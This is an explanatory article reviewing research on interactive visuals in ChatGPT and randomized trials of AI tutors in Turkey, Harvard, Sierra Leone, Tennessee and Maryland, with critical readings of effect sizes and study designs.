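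The visuals also change or disappear as the conversation moves on. A student who wants to use one again before an exam can download it or save it as an artifact, Anthropic's name for a piece of work that the user can keep, revise and publish. A teacher can check a saved version and give it to the whole class.

### Checked content on few topics, or unchecked content on any

The main advantage of a prepared module is that people can examine it before students rely on it, whereas an AI can generate an interface for a student on almost any topic, which is the main reason to use one. The table compares the tools by who makes examination in advance possible and what a teacher can control.

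| Tool | Who decides what the figure shows | Checks before a student sees it | What a teacher can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhET | PhET's designers | Interviews with students, followed by revisions | Which simulation to use and the activity around it |
| GeoGebra | The author of each activity | Up to the author | Almost everything, including the formulas |
| Desmos activities | The activity's author, who may be a teacher | Vary by activity | Content, pace and which screens are open |
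| March modules | OpenAI, most likely | OpenAI has not described them | The wording of the prompt |
| Intelligent UI | The AI model | OpenAI can test the components, but not every finished interface | The wording of the prompt |

Prepared modules are slow to make. PhET has averaged perhaps five to ten simulations a year over more than 20 years. Even a large library can't cover every question a student might have, such as how the fish in a local lake would recover under three different catch limits. An AI can try to generate a simulation for that question in one answer, using the numbers from the student's worksheet.

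Mistakes are also easier to fix in a prepared module. If thousands of students use the same lens figure and one teacher reports a mistake, the makers can correct it for everyone. When a student reports a mistake in a generated interface, OpenAI may use the report to improve the model, but there is no shared figure to correct. The next student may get a different interface with the same mistake, or a correct one.

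A program could do some of the checking automatically by entering known values, such as sides of 3 and 4, and confirming that the hypotenuse is 5. It would be much harder to automate PhET's interviews, which reveal what students think a picture means. For instance, a student could see moving dots in a wire and decide that the battery makes new electrons and the bulb uses them up, even if every number in the figure is correct.

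The trade-off is less severe for the most familiar topics. GPT-6 is very unlikely to get the Pythagorean theorem wrong, because the formula is short and appears in many textbooks. Checking therefore matters least for many of the topics that already have prepared modules. It matters more for a topic like a stalling wing, where the simplest formula stops being accurate partway through the slider's range and there may be no prepared module.

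This makes a mixed approach attractive. ChatGPT could show a prepared module when one exists, generate an interface when it doesn't, and label each one so students know which they're using. OpenAI hasn't said that it works this way. Teachers can already do something similar by using PhET for the topics it covers and generating visuals for the rest, then testing the controls before the lesson. OpenAI's plugin for K–12 educators can create such visuals, but only in ChatGPT Edu and school districts' ChatGPT for Teachers.

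A student working alone has no one to do that first test. They can ask ChatGPT for the formula behind the interface, compare it with a textbook and try a few values with obvious answers. For example, a wing that isn't moving in still air should have no lift. These checks would catch a badly wrong formula but not the missing stall, because a student who has never heard of stalling has no reason to question a line that keeps going up.

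## Do interactive visuals teach better than text or still pictures?

Students usually learn more from words with pictures than from words alone, and moving or interactive pictures often help a little more. The size of the benefit varies a lot, depending on what the comparison group used, what the students already knew and whether anyone guided them.

OpenAI's March post cautiously claims that visual, interactive learning "can lead to stronger conceptual understanding than traditional instruction for many students", and cites one research article as support. "Traditional instruction" could mean a textbook page, a diagram on a whiteboard, a lecture or a lab with real equipment. An interactive visual might teach better than one of these and worse than another, so it makes sense to look at each comparison separately.

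### How pictures help, and how they get in the way

People can hold only a few new things in working memory at once, so a lesson that demands too much attention leaves little for learning. *Are All Domains the Same?* (Liu, Ji and Guo, 2026) describes three kinds of this demand, which is called cognitive load.

Intrinsic load comes from how hard the material is for a particular student. The lens equation has a high intrinsic load for a beginner because its three distances affect one another. Extraneous load comes from poor presentation, as when a student has to hunt for the part of a diagram that matches the letter f. Germane load is the useful effort of working out how the ideas fit together. A good figure reduces extraneous load, which leaves the student more attention for the useful effort.

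Pictures may also get around part of the limit. According to a popular theory of multimedia learning, the mind processes words and images in separate systems. If so, a student can take in a short explanation with a diagram more easily than the same information in text alone.

Formulas and graphs can support each other too. A framework by the psychologist Shaaron Ainsworth describes three ways this happens. First, one representation can supply what another lacks. In Ohm's law, the formula gives the exact current, and the graph shows the curve flattening out. Second, one representation can stop a student from misreading another. A student who reads a² + b² = c² as a + b = c can see from the figure that this is wrong, because a triangle with those sides would be flat. Third, comparing several representations can lead a student to a more general idea, such as what it means for one quantity to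 shrink as another grows.

Students have to connect the representations to get these benefits, and a bad layout makes that harder. *Five Strategies for Optimizing Instructional Materials* (Castro-Alonso, de Koning and colleagues, 2021) cites two meta-analyses of studies comparing text placed next to the matching part of a picture with text placed farther away. Keeping them together had an average effect size of 0.72 in one and 0.63 in the other. These are large benefits for a change in layout, although several recent attempts to replicate individual experiments found no difference. In a long ChatGPT answer, the triangle could scroll off the screen before the student reaches the sentence that explains it.

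Adding text to a diagram sometimes hinders learning. In a 1991 experiment, students learning how blood flows through the heart and lungs did best with the diagram alone, or with the text far enough away to ignore. The diagram made sense without the text, so reading the text too was wasted effort. A student who already understands a module's figure may gain little from the paragraphs around it.

Movement adds another difficulty because viewers have to remember an animation's earlier frames, whereas a still diagram stays on the page. A slider is better than an animation in this respect because the student can stop it. But when the student drags one side of the triangle from 3 to 6, the hypotenuse changes from 5 to 7.21 and the 5 disappears, so the student has to remember it or write it down to compare the two.

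### Four averages

Four meta-analyses cover most of the comparisons OpenAI's phrase could include. Liu and colleagues compared mathematics lessons that used several types of representation with lessons that used only one. *Gender Imbalance in Instructional Dynamic Versus Static Visualizations* (Castro-Alonso, Wong and colleagues, 2019) compared moving visuals with still ones. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of Dynamic mathematics Software* (He, Yuan and Kiliçman, 2024) examined software such as GeoGebra in school mathematics. *Learning from physical and virtual investigation* (2023) covers experiments on a screen and with real equipment.

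| What the researchers compared | Studies | Average effect size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several representations with one, in mathematics | 15 | 0.29 | Liu and colleagues |
| Moving visuals with still ones | 46, with 5,474 participants | 0.23 | Castro-Alonso and colleagues |
| Dynamic mathematics software with other teaching | 68 | 0.82 | He and colleagues |
| Virtual experiments with physical ones | 35, with 3,303 participants | 0.14 in favor of virtual, which could be chance | *Learning from physical and virtual investigation* |

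On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the effect size of 0.23 for animation equals 2.3 points, and the 0.82 for mathematics software equals 8.2. The comparison groups were different, so these figures don't show that the software is more than three times as good as animation.

### Several representations or one

The average of 0.29 is the most direct support for putting a figure next to a formula. But it comes from only 15 studies, and the plausible range runs from 0.07, which is barely noticeable, to 0.50. Results also varied a lot between studies, and the topic seems to be one reason.

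Liu and colleagues report that a course combining algebra, tables of numbers and graphs helped students understand exponential and logarithmic functions. But they also report that students solving probability word problems did worse with visuals, apparently because interpreting the pictures took up attention they needed for the problem.

Compound interest and exponential decay are on OpenAI's list of topics, and their graphs show something that is hard to see in the formula. But with the coin-flip probability chart in TechRadar's review, a student has to work out what each square represents before the chart is useful.

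### Moving pictures or still ones

The 2019 meta-analysis by Castro-Alonso and colleagues included only experiments that assigned students at random. About three-quarters of the comparisons involved university students, and about the same share covered science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Its effect size of 0.23 means that the average student who saw moving visuals would do better than about 59% of those who saw still ones.

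Even this small advantage may not all come from movement. In earlier work, some of the same researchers listed seven other ways in which the two groups' materials often differ, including size, realism and interaction. If a group that watches a large color animation scores higher than one given a small printed diagram, the color or size could be the reason. If only the first group can click on things, the benefit may come from interaction instead.

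The choice of studies also matters. The researchers wanted to test whether the mix of men and women affected the results, so they left out 48 studies that met every other requirement but didn't report the mix, more than the 46 they kept. They found a larger advantage for moving visuals, 0.36, in groups with a higher proportion of men, and suggest that differences in spatial ability might be involved. But the mix wasn't assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as the subject they were studying.

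The main limitation in applying this average to ChatGPT's modules is that "dynamic" visuals included ordinary videos and animations as well as simulations. Students watching a video of a triangle changing shape don't choose which side to change, so the average is better evidence about showing students change than about letting them control it.

### Why is the result for mathematics software so large?

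The tools in the meta-analysis by He and colleagues are the most similar to ChatGPT's modules, because students can change the figures and formulas themselves. An effect size of 0.82 means the average student with the software would do better than about 79% of the students without it. If a few minutes with a ChatGPT module had the same effect, few other ways of teaching would achieve as much in so little time.

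There are good reasons to doubt that the software alone would teach better than the usual lessons. In studies of this kind, one class typically uses the software for a series of lessons while another has its usual ones. The software class often also gets a new lesson plan, more discussion and a teacher who is keen to make it work. Choosing the class at random doesn't separate these effects, because the lesson plan comes with the software, so the experiment measures their combined effect.

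The test can also favor the software. If students spend three weeks dragging the corners of triangles and the researchers write a test about what happens when the corners move, the class that didn't use the software is at a disadvantage. Researchers are also more likely to publish a small study when it has an exciting result, which pushes up the average. These are general risks in this type of research and may affect some of the 68 studies much more than others.

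Other meta-analyses of technology in school mathematics have mostly found smaller effects. *Advancing Conceptual Understanding* (Sofroniou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) lists average effects of 0.42, 0.48 and 0.68 for digital technology in general and 0.13 for video games. In the review that found 0.68, effects were smaller in studies with a control group than in those without one.

That pattern arises because, without a control group, researchers compare the same students before and after the lessons and attribute everything they learned in between to the technology.

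Sofroniou and colleagues reviewed 88 studies of university mathematics and found that visualization tools had the highest average improvement in performance, 39%. But they included studies that tested students before and after with no comparison group. A class that goes from 50 points to 69.5 has improved by 39%, and it might have improved by 30% with a textbook. The percentage also depends on the starting score. A gain of 19.5 points from 50 and a gain of 7.8 points from 20 are both 39% improvements, so the figure can't be compared directly with an effect size.

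### Virtual or physical experiments

A lab with real equipment is traditional instruction, but it is also interactive. A student who swaps one resistor for another sees the current change, just as in a simulation. Comparing labs with simulations tests whether the screen itself affects learning.

Doing an investigation virtually rather than physically made little difference on average. *Learning from physical and virtual investigation* covers only studies in which both groups did the same investigation with similar teaching. Of the 35 studies, 26 found no clear difference in conceptual knowledge, seven favored the virtual version and two favored the physical one. This is a fairer comparison than one between a class using software and a class with different lessons, which may partly explain why the average difference is so much smaller.

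The details are more encouraging for ChatGPT. Virtual experiments had a clear advantage over physical ones (effect size 0.30) when touching the equipment taught students nothing about the concept. This probably applies to Ohm's law, because students can't feel a resistor's resistance by holding it. When touch did provide useful information, there was no clear difference. Hooke's law may be an example, since a student who pulls a spring can feel the force increase. Virtual experiments also did better against physical ones among young adults than among children and teenagers, so college students may have more to gain than high school students.

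A simulation can show things that are invisible in a real lab. *Leveraging generative artificial intelligence for simulation-based physics experiments* (Ben-Zion, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of teaching university students about electric potential, which describes how much energy a charge would have at each point in space. Some students measured voltages in a tub of conductive liquid, and some used a finished simulation in which they could add and drag charges. The rest asked Anthropic's Claude to write a similar simulation, then checked it and asked for improvements.

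Both simulation groups did much better than the equipment group on five questions at the end of the lab. The type of lab accounted for about 36% of the variation in scores. Scores did not clearly differ between students who used the finished simulation and those who made one with Claude. This is one of the few direct comparisons of prepared and generated interactive visuals, and the result is encouraging for generated ones. However, the researchers supplied a long, detailed first prompt and told students to test the physics, so the result may not apply to a student who asks ChatGPT a quick question and accepts whatever appears.

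The advantage over real equipment is less certain. Only one of the seven lab sections used the equipment, and its teaching assistant taught no other section, so a less effective assistant could have produced some of the gap. The equipment group also had to study extra material, including charges of different shapes.

By the midterm exam a few weeks later, the advantage had disappeared, even on the questions about electric potential, and it didn't return on the final. The researchers suggest that lectures, homework and review sessions helped the equipment group catch up. In a 2005 study with PhET simulations, the advantage lasted until the end of the term, but that course had less interactive teaching afterward. A simulation may matter most for students who won't get another good explanation, which could include many people who learn alone with ChatGPT.

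### Is more control better?

In an experiment with 235 biology students, Koć-Januchta, Höffler and colleagues (2020) found that students who could control what they saw learned less (*Is too much help an obstacle?*).

In one experiment, students learned about photosynthesis from an animation or a series of still pictures, with a spoken explanation. Researchers randomly gave some students controls for pausing, playing, rewinding and skipping forward. The others watched at a fixed pace. The students without controls learned more.

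This is a problem for cognitive load theory, which recommends letting students pause to give them time to process a picture before it disappears. Deciding when to pause may have distracted students, or they may have skipped parts they wrongly thought they understood. Even the students who were best at thinking in pictures did worse when they controlled the pace of the still images.

The experiment shows that adding controls can make a lesson worse, which is a good reason to test a slider before assuming that it helps. It doesn't show that sliders are harmful, because a pause button only changes when a student sees something. With a slider, a student could double the amount of light and watch the plant respond, which nobody in the experiment could do.

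*Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) describes another experiment, which tested short interactive lessons on four AI topics. Some participants used the interactive lessons, some read the same content as a static PDF, and others had no lesson. According to a summary in *PatchLens* (2026), the interactive version improved understanding of three topics: fairness, diversity and data representation.

On the fourth topic, large language models, scores fell in every group, including the one that had no lesson. The researchers suspect that language models are less intuitive than the other topics. That might explain why the lesson failed, but people who had no lesson also did worse, so the test or fatigue may be to blame. *Transformer Explainer* (2024), however, reports that people who used an interactive visual tool on how these models work understood more than people who read a blog post or watched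 a video.

### Guidance and prior knowledge

Guidance makes a large difference to how much students learn by experimenting. *Learning from physical and virtual investigation* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which students who investigated without guidance learned less than students who had the material explained to them, while students who investigated with guidance learned more.

Using a slider with no instructions is close to unguided investigation. ChatGPT's written explanation provides some guidance, but an explanation of Ohm's law may not tell the student to keep the voltage fixed, try three resistances and look for a pattern.

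In *CircuTutor*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what guidance adds when students already have an interactive tool. They randomly assigned 30 students to two groups of 15, and each student spent 20 minutes on four circuit problems. The comparison group had a handout, written explanations of the answers and an ordinary circuit simulator. The other group used CircuTutor, which let them change voltages, resistances and switches but hid how bright the bulbs would be until they had committed to an answer. It then animated the change, explained it step by step, suggested what the student had misunderstood and set a follow-up exercise.

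The CircuTutor group averaged 74% on a test of the same concepts, compared with 59% for the other group. This fits the idea that students should predict a result before they see it, but the tool also provided feedback and extra practice, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the three.

The result is less reliable than it looks because the comparison group's average fell 14 points from the 73% it scored before the lesson. Students rarely forget that much about circuits while studying them for 20 minutes, so the second test may have been harder, or the groups may have been too small to give a stable average. On unfamiliar circuits, which are a better test of conceptual understanding, the CircuTutor group scored 72% and the comparison group 75%, a difference that could easily be chance. These scores don't support Luo and colleagues' conclusion that CircuTutor improved performance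 on the unfamiliar circuits.

The 2021 review by Castro-Alonso and colleagues suggests that beginners may do better when a teacher or designer manages the lesson, and more advanced students when they manage it themselves. A beginner may move a slider without knowing, as an expert would, which variable is worth changing.

Some research has found that beginners benefit most from seeing several representations, and that the benefit shrinks as students learn more. A student who can already imagine a figure doesn't need to see it. So beginners may gain the most from having a figure next to the formula. Having to decide what to do with the figure may help them least, so a sensible answer would also suggest two or three specific things to try.

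A student's age or grade is a poor guide to whether interactive visuals will help. Liu and colleagues cite a review that found no difference between educational levels in multimedia learning. A college student who has never studied optics may know less about the lens equation than a 15-year-old who is keen on photography.

### What carries over to a module inside a chat?

The benefit of adding a picture to words probably carries over best to ChatGPT's modules, because they show a picture with text even before the user interacts with them. The 0.82 result for mathematics software carries over least, because it came from school lessons, where a teacher can set a task and discuss what the class found. Someone using ChatGPT may spend two minutes with the triangle and move on.

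*Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2026) provides some direct evidence about pictures in a chat. It reports a randomized trial in which 124 adults who had majored in biology had 15 to 25 minutes to learn about meiosis, the type of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. One group used a chatbot that included textbook images in its answers, one used the same chatbot without images, and one used a search tool for the textbook.

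Students who used the chatbot with images averaged 7.24 out of 10 on an immediate test, compared with 6.55 for the text-only chatbot and 6.77 for the search tool. The difference between the two chatbots corresponds to an effect size of about 0.6. The image chatbot's lead over the search tool was smaller and could be due to chance, so it did not clearly teach better than an illustrated textbook.

Seven of the ten test questions involved visuals, which may have helped the group that had seen more of them. Even so, the trial is good evidence that a chatbot should include relevant pictures when it explains a visual topic. The trial can't show whether sliders would add anything, because it used still images.

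Participants' opinions of the tools were a poor guide to how much they had learned. They rated the text-only chatbot about as easy to use and engaging as the one with images, and better than the search tool, even though its users had the lowest test scores. Pictures can also make students overconfident, because recognizing an image can feel like understanding the material.

The same caution applies to studies that measure effort. *LivePhys* (2026) describes an experiment in which 10 undergraduates used interactive simulations made from physics problems and 10 used the textbook versions. The simulation group reported much less mental demand, effort and frustration. The simulations may have removed pointless difficulty, or the students may have done less of the thinking.

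*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing sliders against a chatbot. Sixteen computer science students each studied some theorems with an interactive proof and others with a written proof and Google's Gemini chatbot. The interactive version let students choose a number with a slider, see each step of the proof worked out for that number, and find out which step failed when the theorem didn't apply.

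On comprehension questions answered from memory, the students averaged 2.59 out of 3 after using the interactive proofs and 1.67 after using the chatbot. They were no better at putting the steps of a proof in order after using the interactive proofs. This makes sense if trying different numbers helps people see why a proof works without helping them memorize it. The result is promising, but the study was small and nearly all the students had already taken a course on proofs.

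The interactive proofs also showed the calculation at every step, and the students rated this as useful as the slider. A ChatGPT module that shows only the final result may not produce the same benefit.

The evidence is thin. An even smaller study, *From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction* (2026), tested interactive and ordinary chatbot explanations of proofs on eight participants. They scored 80% on a quiz with the interactive version and 77.5% with the ordinary one. One person scoring 20 points higher would account for that difference.

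It is unclear how much students gain from being able to ask ChatGPT about a module's figure. *Transforming Science Learning Materials in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a review in which simulations with AI-supported characters beat simulations without them, with an effect size of 0.43. But Wermann, Avila and colleagues found no such benefit in a randomized experiment with 152 people, reported in *AI-based Verbal and Visual Scaffolding in a Serious Game* (2026).

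In one study, participants played a puzzle game about quantum technology. Some played alone, some could chat with an AI character, and some could also ask the character to demonstrate a move. All three groups learned about the same amount. Most players who used the character asked about the level they were on or what to do next, and few discussed the science in depth. Someone who asks ChatGPT only for the answer to a problem could miss the benefit of an interactive module in the same way.

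Students may also ignore the interactive part. *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared a worked example delivered by a chatbot with a matching one on a static page. The researchers found no clear extra benefit from the chatbot. When 46 students could choose their materials for a later homework assignment, most used only the static example and very few used only the chatbot. The researchers note that students may rate a format highly and still not choose it.

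None of these experiments tested ChatGPT's own modules. A good test would randomly give some students an answer with a triangle they could adjust using sliders, and give the others the same answer with a still triangle. Both groups would solve problems they hadn't seen before and take a second test several weeks later. The researchers would also record which students moved the sliders, because even a well-designed module is unlikely to help students who only read the text.

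## Do students learn more with an AI tutor?

Students sometimes learn more with an AI tutor, meaning a chatbot set up to help people study. In large randomized trials published in 2026, the effects range from a gain of about a third of a standard deviation to a slightly larger loss. These differences probably depend more on how students used the chatbot and how researchers measured learning than on the quality of the chatbot.

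None of these trials tested the modules that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2026. The trials are still relevant because a student who doesn't understand a module's figure will probably ask ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT then acts as a tutor.

### OpenAI's test of study mode

OpenAI's own evidence is about study mode, the ChatGPT setting that guides students step by step. On 4 March 2026, six days before releasing the modules, the company published early results from a randomized study of more than 300 college students preparing for neuroscience and microeconomics exams.

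OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes three groups of students. One studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI-generated overviews turned off. The other two used versions of study mode that guided students in slightly different ways, in timed sessions of about 40 minutes before each exam. All the students took quizzes beforehand so OpenAI could adjust for what they already knew.

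In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the comparison group. In neuroscience, they also scored somewhat higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI says technical problems reduced the time some of them spent studying for that exam.

These results include everyone who had access to study mode, even students who hardly used it. Researchers call this an intention-to-treat estimate. It is usually smaller than the effect on students who used the tool as planned, but it is a better guide to what would happen if a college gave everyone access.

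The 15% depends on the starting score, as do the percentage gains reported for university mathematics, so it can't be compared directly with the effect sizes in other trials.

More importantly, nobody in the study used ordinary ChatGPT. The microeconomics result therefore suggests that study mode can be better than searching the web, but it doesn't show that guiding students works better than giving them answers, which is the reason for having study mode. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and it described the analysis as unfinished. The study didn't test the visual modules, so it provides no evidence about whether their sliders help students learn.

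### Better practice, worse exams

A student with a chatbot can do much better on homework without learning more. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) shows this most clearly, in an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey.

After a teacher's lesson, the students worked on practice problems. One group had no AI. A second could use GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, without restrictions. A third used a version restricted to guiding students as a tutor would. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

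Tech & Learning reports that the students with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better than the group without AI on the practice problems but 17% worse on the exam. Those with the tutor version did 127% better on the practice problems and about the same on the exam.

The drop probably happened because students let the chatbot do the reasoning the practice was meant to teach. The tutor version seems to have prevented that harm, but its users did no better on the exam than the comparison group, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots worked very well.

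The same problem makes course grades hard to interpret. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), Hausman and colleagues studied the records of roughly 36,000 students at an Israeli university. After ChatGPT came out, average grades rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses that relied mostly on take-home work, compared with other courses. Hausman and colleagues interpret this as AI replacing students' effort, with no matching gain in skill.

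### An AI tutor at Harvard

Another 2025 paper, *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* by Kestin and colleagues, had a much more encouraging result. It compared an AI tutor with a physics class at Harvard. Each of the 194 students studied surface tension and fluid flow, one in class and the other with the AI tutor at home, in random order.

The class was a strong comparison because experienced instructors taught it with discussion and problem-solving instead of a plain lecture. Students still gained roughly twice as much from the AI lesson, as measured by a test immediately afterward. They also said they felt more engaged and motivated with the AI, the Harvard Gazette (2024) reports.

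The researchers wrote instructions for each lesson so that the tutor would teach like an experienced instructor, and staff supervised scheduled sessions at home over Zoom. This was very different from simply giving students a chatbot. KQED notes that it isn't clear whether even highly motivated Harvard students would use the tutor regularly on their own.

The experiment shows that an AI tutor can teach a well-planned physics lesson very effectively, but it covered only two lessons, so it doesn't show how much physics a student would know at the end of a semester.

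### Sierra Leone: a tutor in the lesson plan

The strongest positive result from an ordinary school setting comes from Sierra Leone, where teachers used Google's Gemini in math classes for eight weeks. Google's LearnLM team and the education organization Fab AI ran the trial and published the details in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026).

The trial included 1,763 students aged 13 or over, in 48 classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half the classes to use Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that resembles study mode. The rest continued with their usual lessons. Teachers in both groups had already attended the same one-day training.

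Classes with Gemini used it in two of their four weekly math periods, for a planned total of 12 hours. It therefore replaced ordinary teaching time and didn't add any. A typical lesson had four steps:

1. The teacher introduced the goal and checked what students already knew.
2. Students worked with Gemini in pairs, one typing while the other took notes and helped think through the questions.
3. The class discussed what they had learned.
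4. The teacher summarized the main points.

Teachers also wrote the first prompts for students to type and put questions on the board to help them continue.

At the end of the trial, the Gemini classes were 0.26 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The plausible range is 0.03 to 0.49, so the true benefit could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. A separate company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. Students almost certainly took them without Gemini, because teachers were told not to use it outside the planned lessons.

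Google says the gain over eight weeks equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The comparison is with average progress in low- and middle-income countries, where students often learn little in a year. The figures imply that a typical year there adds only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. The same gain would equal much less time in a school system where students progress faster.

Students who were already good at math gained the most. If the trend is a straight line, a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, compared with only about 0.06 for a student who started one standard deviation below it. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, acknowledges this as a challenge because the students who most need help benefited least. Google's researchers suspect that the main barriers are motivation,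 reading ability and experience with computers.

In the same study, about 91% of students' conversations with Gemini were efforts to understand the material or build skills, and only 5% were mainly attempts to get answers. Gemini gave a direct solution in about 2% of its messages. Another Gemini model classified the conversations and messages, so the percentages may be somewhat off, but the pattern is too strong for classification errors to explain.

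The trial can't show how much of the gain came from Gemini. The classes that used it also got computers or tablets, worked in pairs, and had lessons that teachers had planned around a discussion. A third group with the same lesson plan but a good textbook instead of Gemini would have helped separate these effects. The researchers describe the teachers' work as just as essential as Gemini.

### Tennessee: a tutor few students talked to

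In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, under more ordinary conditions and for much longer. Their trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee.

The students were behind in math and already attended small-group sessions, scheduled daily for 25 to 40 minutes. The researchers randomly chose one or two grades in each school to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued as usual, often using other practice software without a chatbot.

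Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions. Students in the trial had free access to it and time set aside for practice, and for most of the trial they could open it with one click, so access should not have been the main obstacle to AI tutoring there.

Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per year than the others, and about 0.08 more in the second year. Some had left the remedial sessions by then because their scores had improved, which lowers the average gain. The researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 for a student who stayed in the program for the whole second year. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers this figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*.

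Even the 0.14 result is for the whole program, including the practice problems. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor found an average gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice, rising to 0.0086 in the classrooms that used the time best. Students in the Tennessee program practiced for about 10.8 hours in the second year. At those rates, practice alone would produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09, and the actual gain was 0.08. The tutor may have helped a little, but these results aren't evidence that it did.

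Oreopoulos and Low could also see what students typed. In the second year, 96% of the students they tracked sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student contacted it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful.

| Type of message to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
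| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A math question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

Bare answers aren't necessarily a bad sign, since short replies are normal when a tutor asks questions. Still, students put mathematical thinking into words in only about one message in seven.

### Maryland: lower grades, but few users

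The third trial had the worst result and is the hardest to interpret. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a study assistant at the University of Maryland in fall 2025. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on materials that instructors chose for each course.

The trial included 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects from English to biology. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose half of the 30 to offer the assistant.

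Where instructors taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. A drop of that size would put the average student with access ahead of only about 36% of those without it. Across all the courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, though the evidence was weaker. The estimated drop was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college as for other students.

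Students with access also participated less on the course website, by 0.90 standard deviations on a measure that includes quizzes, assignments and discussion posts. This does not by itself show that the assistant made students lazy and that their grades fell as a result.

Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever tried the assistant, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the drop of 0.37 standard deviations came entirely from that 15%, they would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. That isn't believable for people who mostly asked a chatbot a few questions.

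If the loss was real, most of it must have come about in some other way. For example, offering an official assistant may have made students more comfortable using other chatbots, or instructors may have changed how they taught. The loss could also be due to chance, because with only thirty instructors, a few strict graders in one group could make a big difference. The participation figure would also fall if instructors set fewer online quizzes, even if students worked just as hard.

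The university seems to share these doubts. Its provost, Jennifer King Rice, who co-wrote the paper, said, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university is still holding off on offering the assistant to everyone.

The trial is good evidence that students may ignore an AI tutor that a university adds to their courses, but much weaker evidence that using one lowers grades.

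### Comparing the conditions

The trials differ in ways that could easily matter more than which company made the chatbot. The table shows three of them.

| Trial | What prompted students to use the AI | Did it give answers? | How researchers measured learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, study mode | Timed study sessions | It usually guided students instead | Exams in two subjects | 15% higher in one, no clear difference in the other |
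| Turkey, unrestricted GPT-4 | Class practice | Yes | Exam without AI | 17% lower |
| Turkey, tutor version | Class practice | It guided students instead | Exam without AI | No difference |
| Harvard | Supervised sessions | It followed instructions for each lesson | Immediate test | About twice the gain |
| Sierra Leone | The teacher's lesson | Rarely | Test by a separate company | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | The student's own choice | No | The district's regular test | +0.06 to 0.08 a year, with the practice software |
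| Maryland | The student's own choice | Usually | Course grades | −0.37 |

### Getting students to use it

In the two trials that let students decide whether to ask for help, most seldom or never did. Other programs have had the same problem. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which students were supposed to have two 30-minute sessions with an AI tutor each week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

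Making the chatbot easier to see may not be enough to get more students to use it. In January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened automatically soon after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students sent it a message. The students who need help may not know what to ask, or may just want to finish the exercise. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but "the issue is that most students don't use it that way."

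Putting an AI tutor on the class timetable can greatly increase how much students use it. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Gemini classes got at least the planned 12 hours, and some classes chose to do more than double that. Google had expected far less, because when use is voluntary, only about 5% of people typically use educational software as much as its makers recommend.

A program in Arizona had a result between these extremes. Teachers there assigned problems on a website called Goblins, where an AI tutor could talk with students aloud and draw on a whiteboard. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that about half of the 6,000 middle school students solved at least two problems a week. Those students later scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used Goblins less. But this wasn't a randomized trial, so the students who used it more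 may just have been more motivated.

### What teachers add

Besides making students log in, teachers can design AI tools for their own classes. The best evidence that this helps university students learn is *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026). The researchers compared score changes in classes that had such tools with those in other classes. Learning rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59.

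This result deserves more weight than the one from Maryland. The researchers measured learning with assessments where students couldn't use AI, typically supervised paper exams. They also compared each class with earlier results, which makes it less likely that a few strict graders caused the difference.

Both trials took place in universities and gave instructors some control. But at Maryland, instructors mostly chose course materials and settings for a ready-made assistant. By default it answered questions directly, and only two instructors had it in tutor mode at the end of the semester. An instructor who designs a tool for a particular class has probably thought harder about how students will use it.

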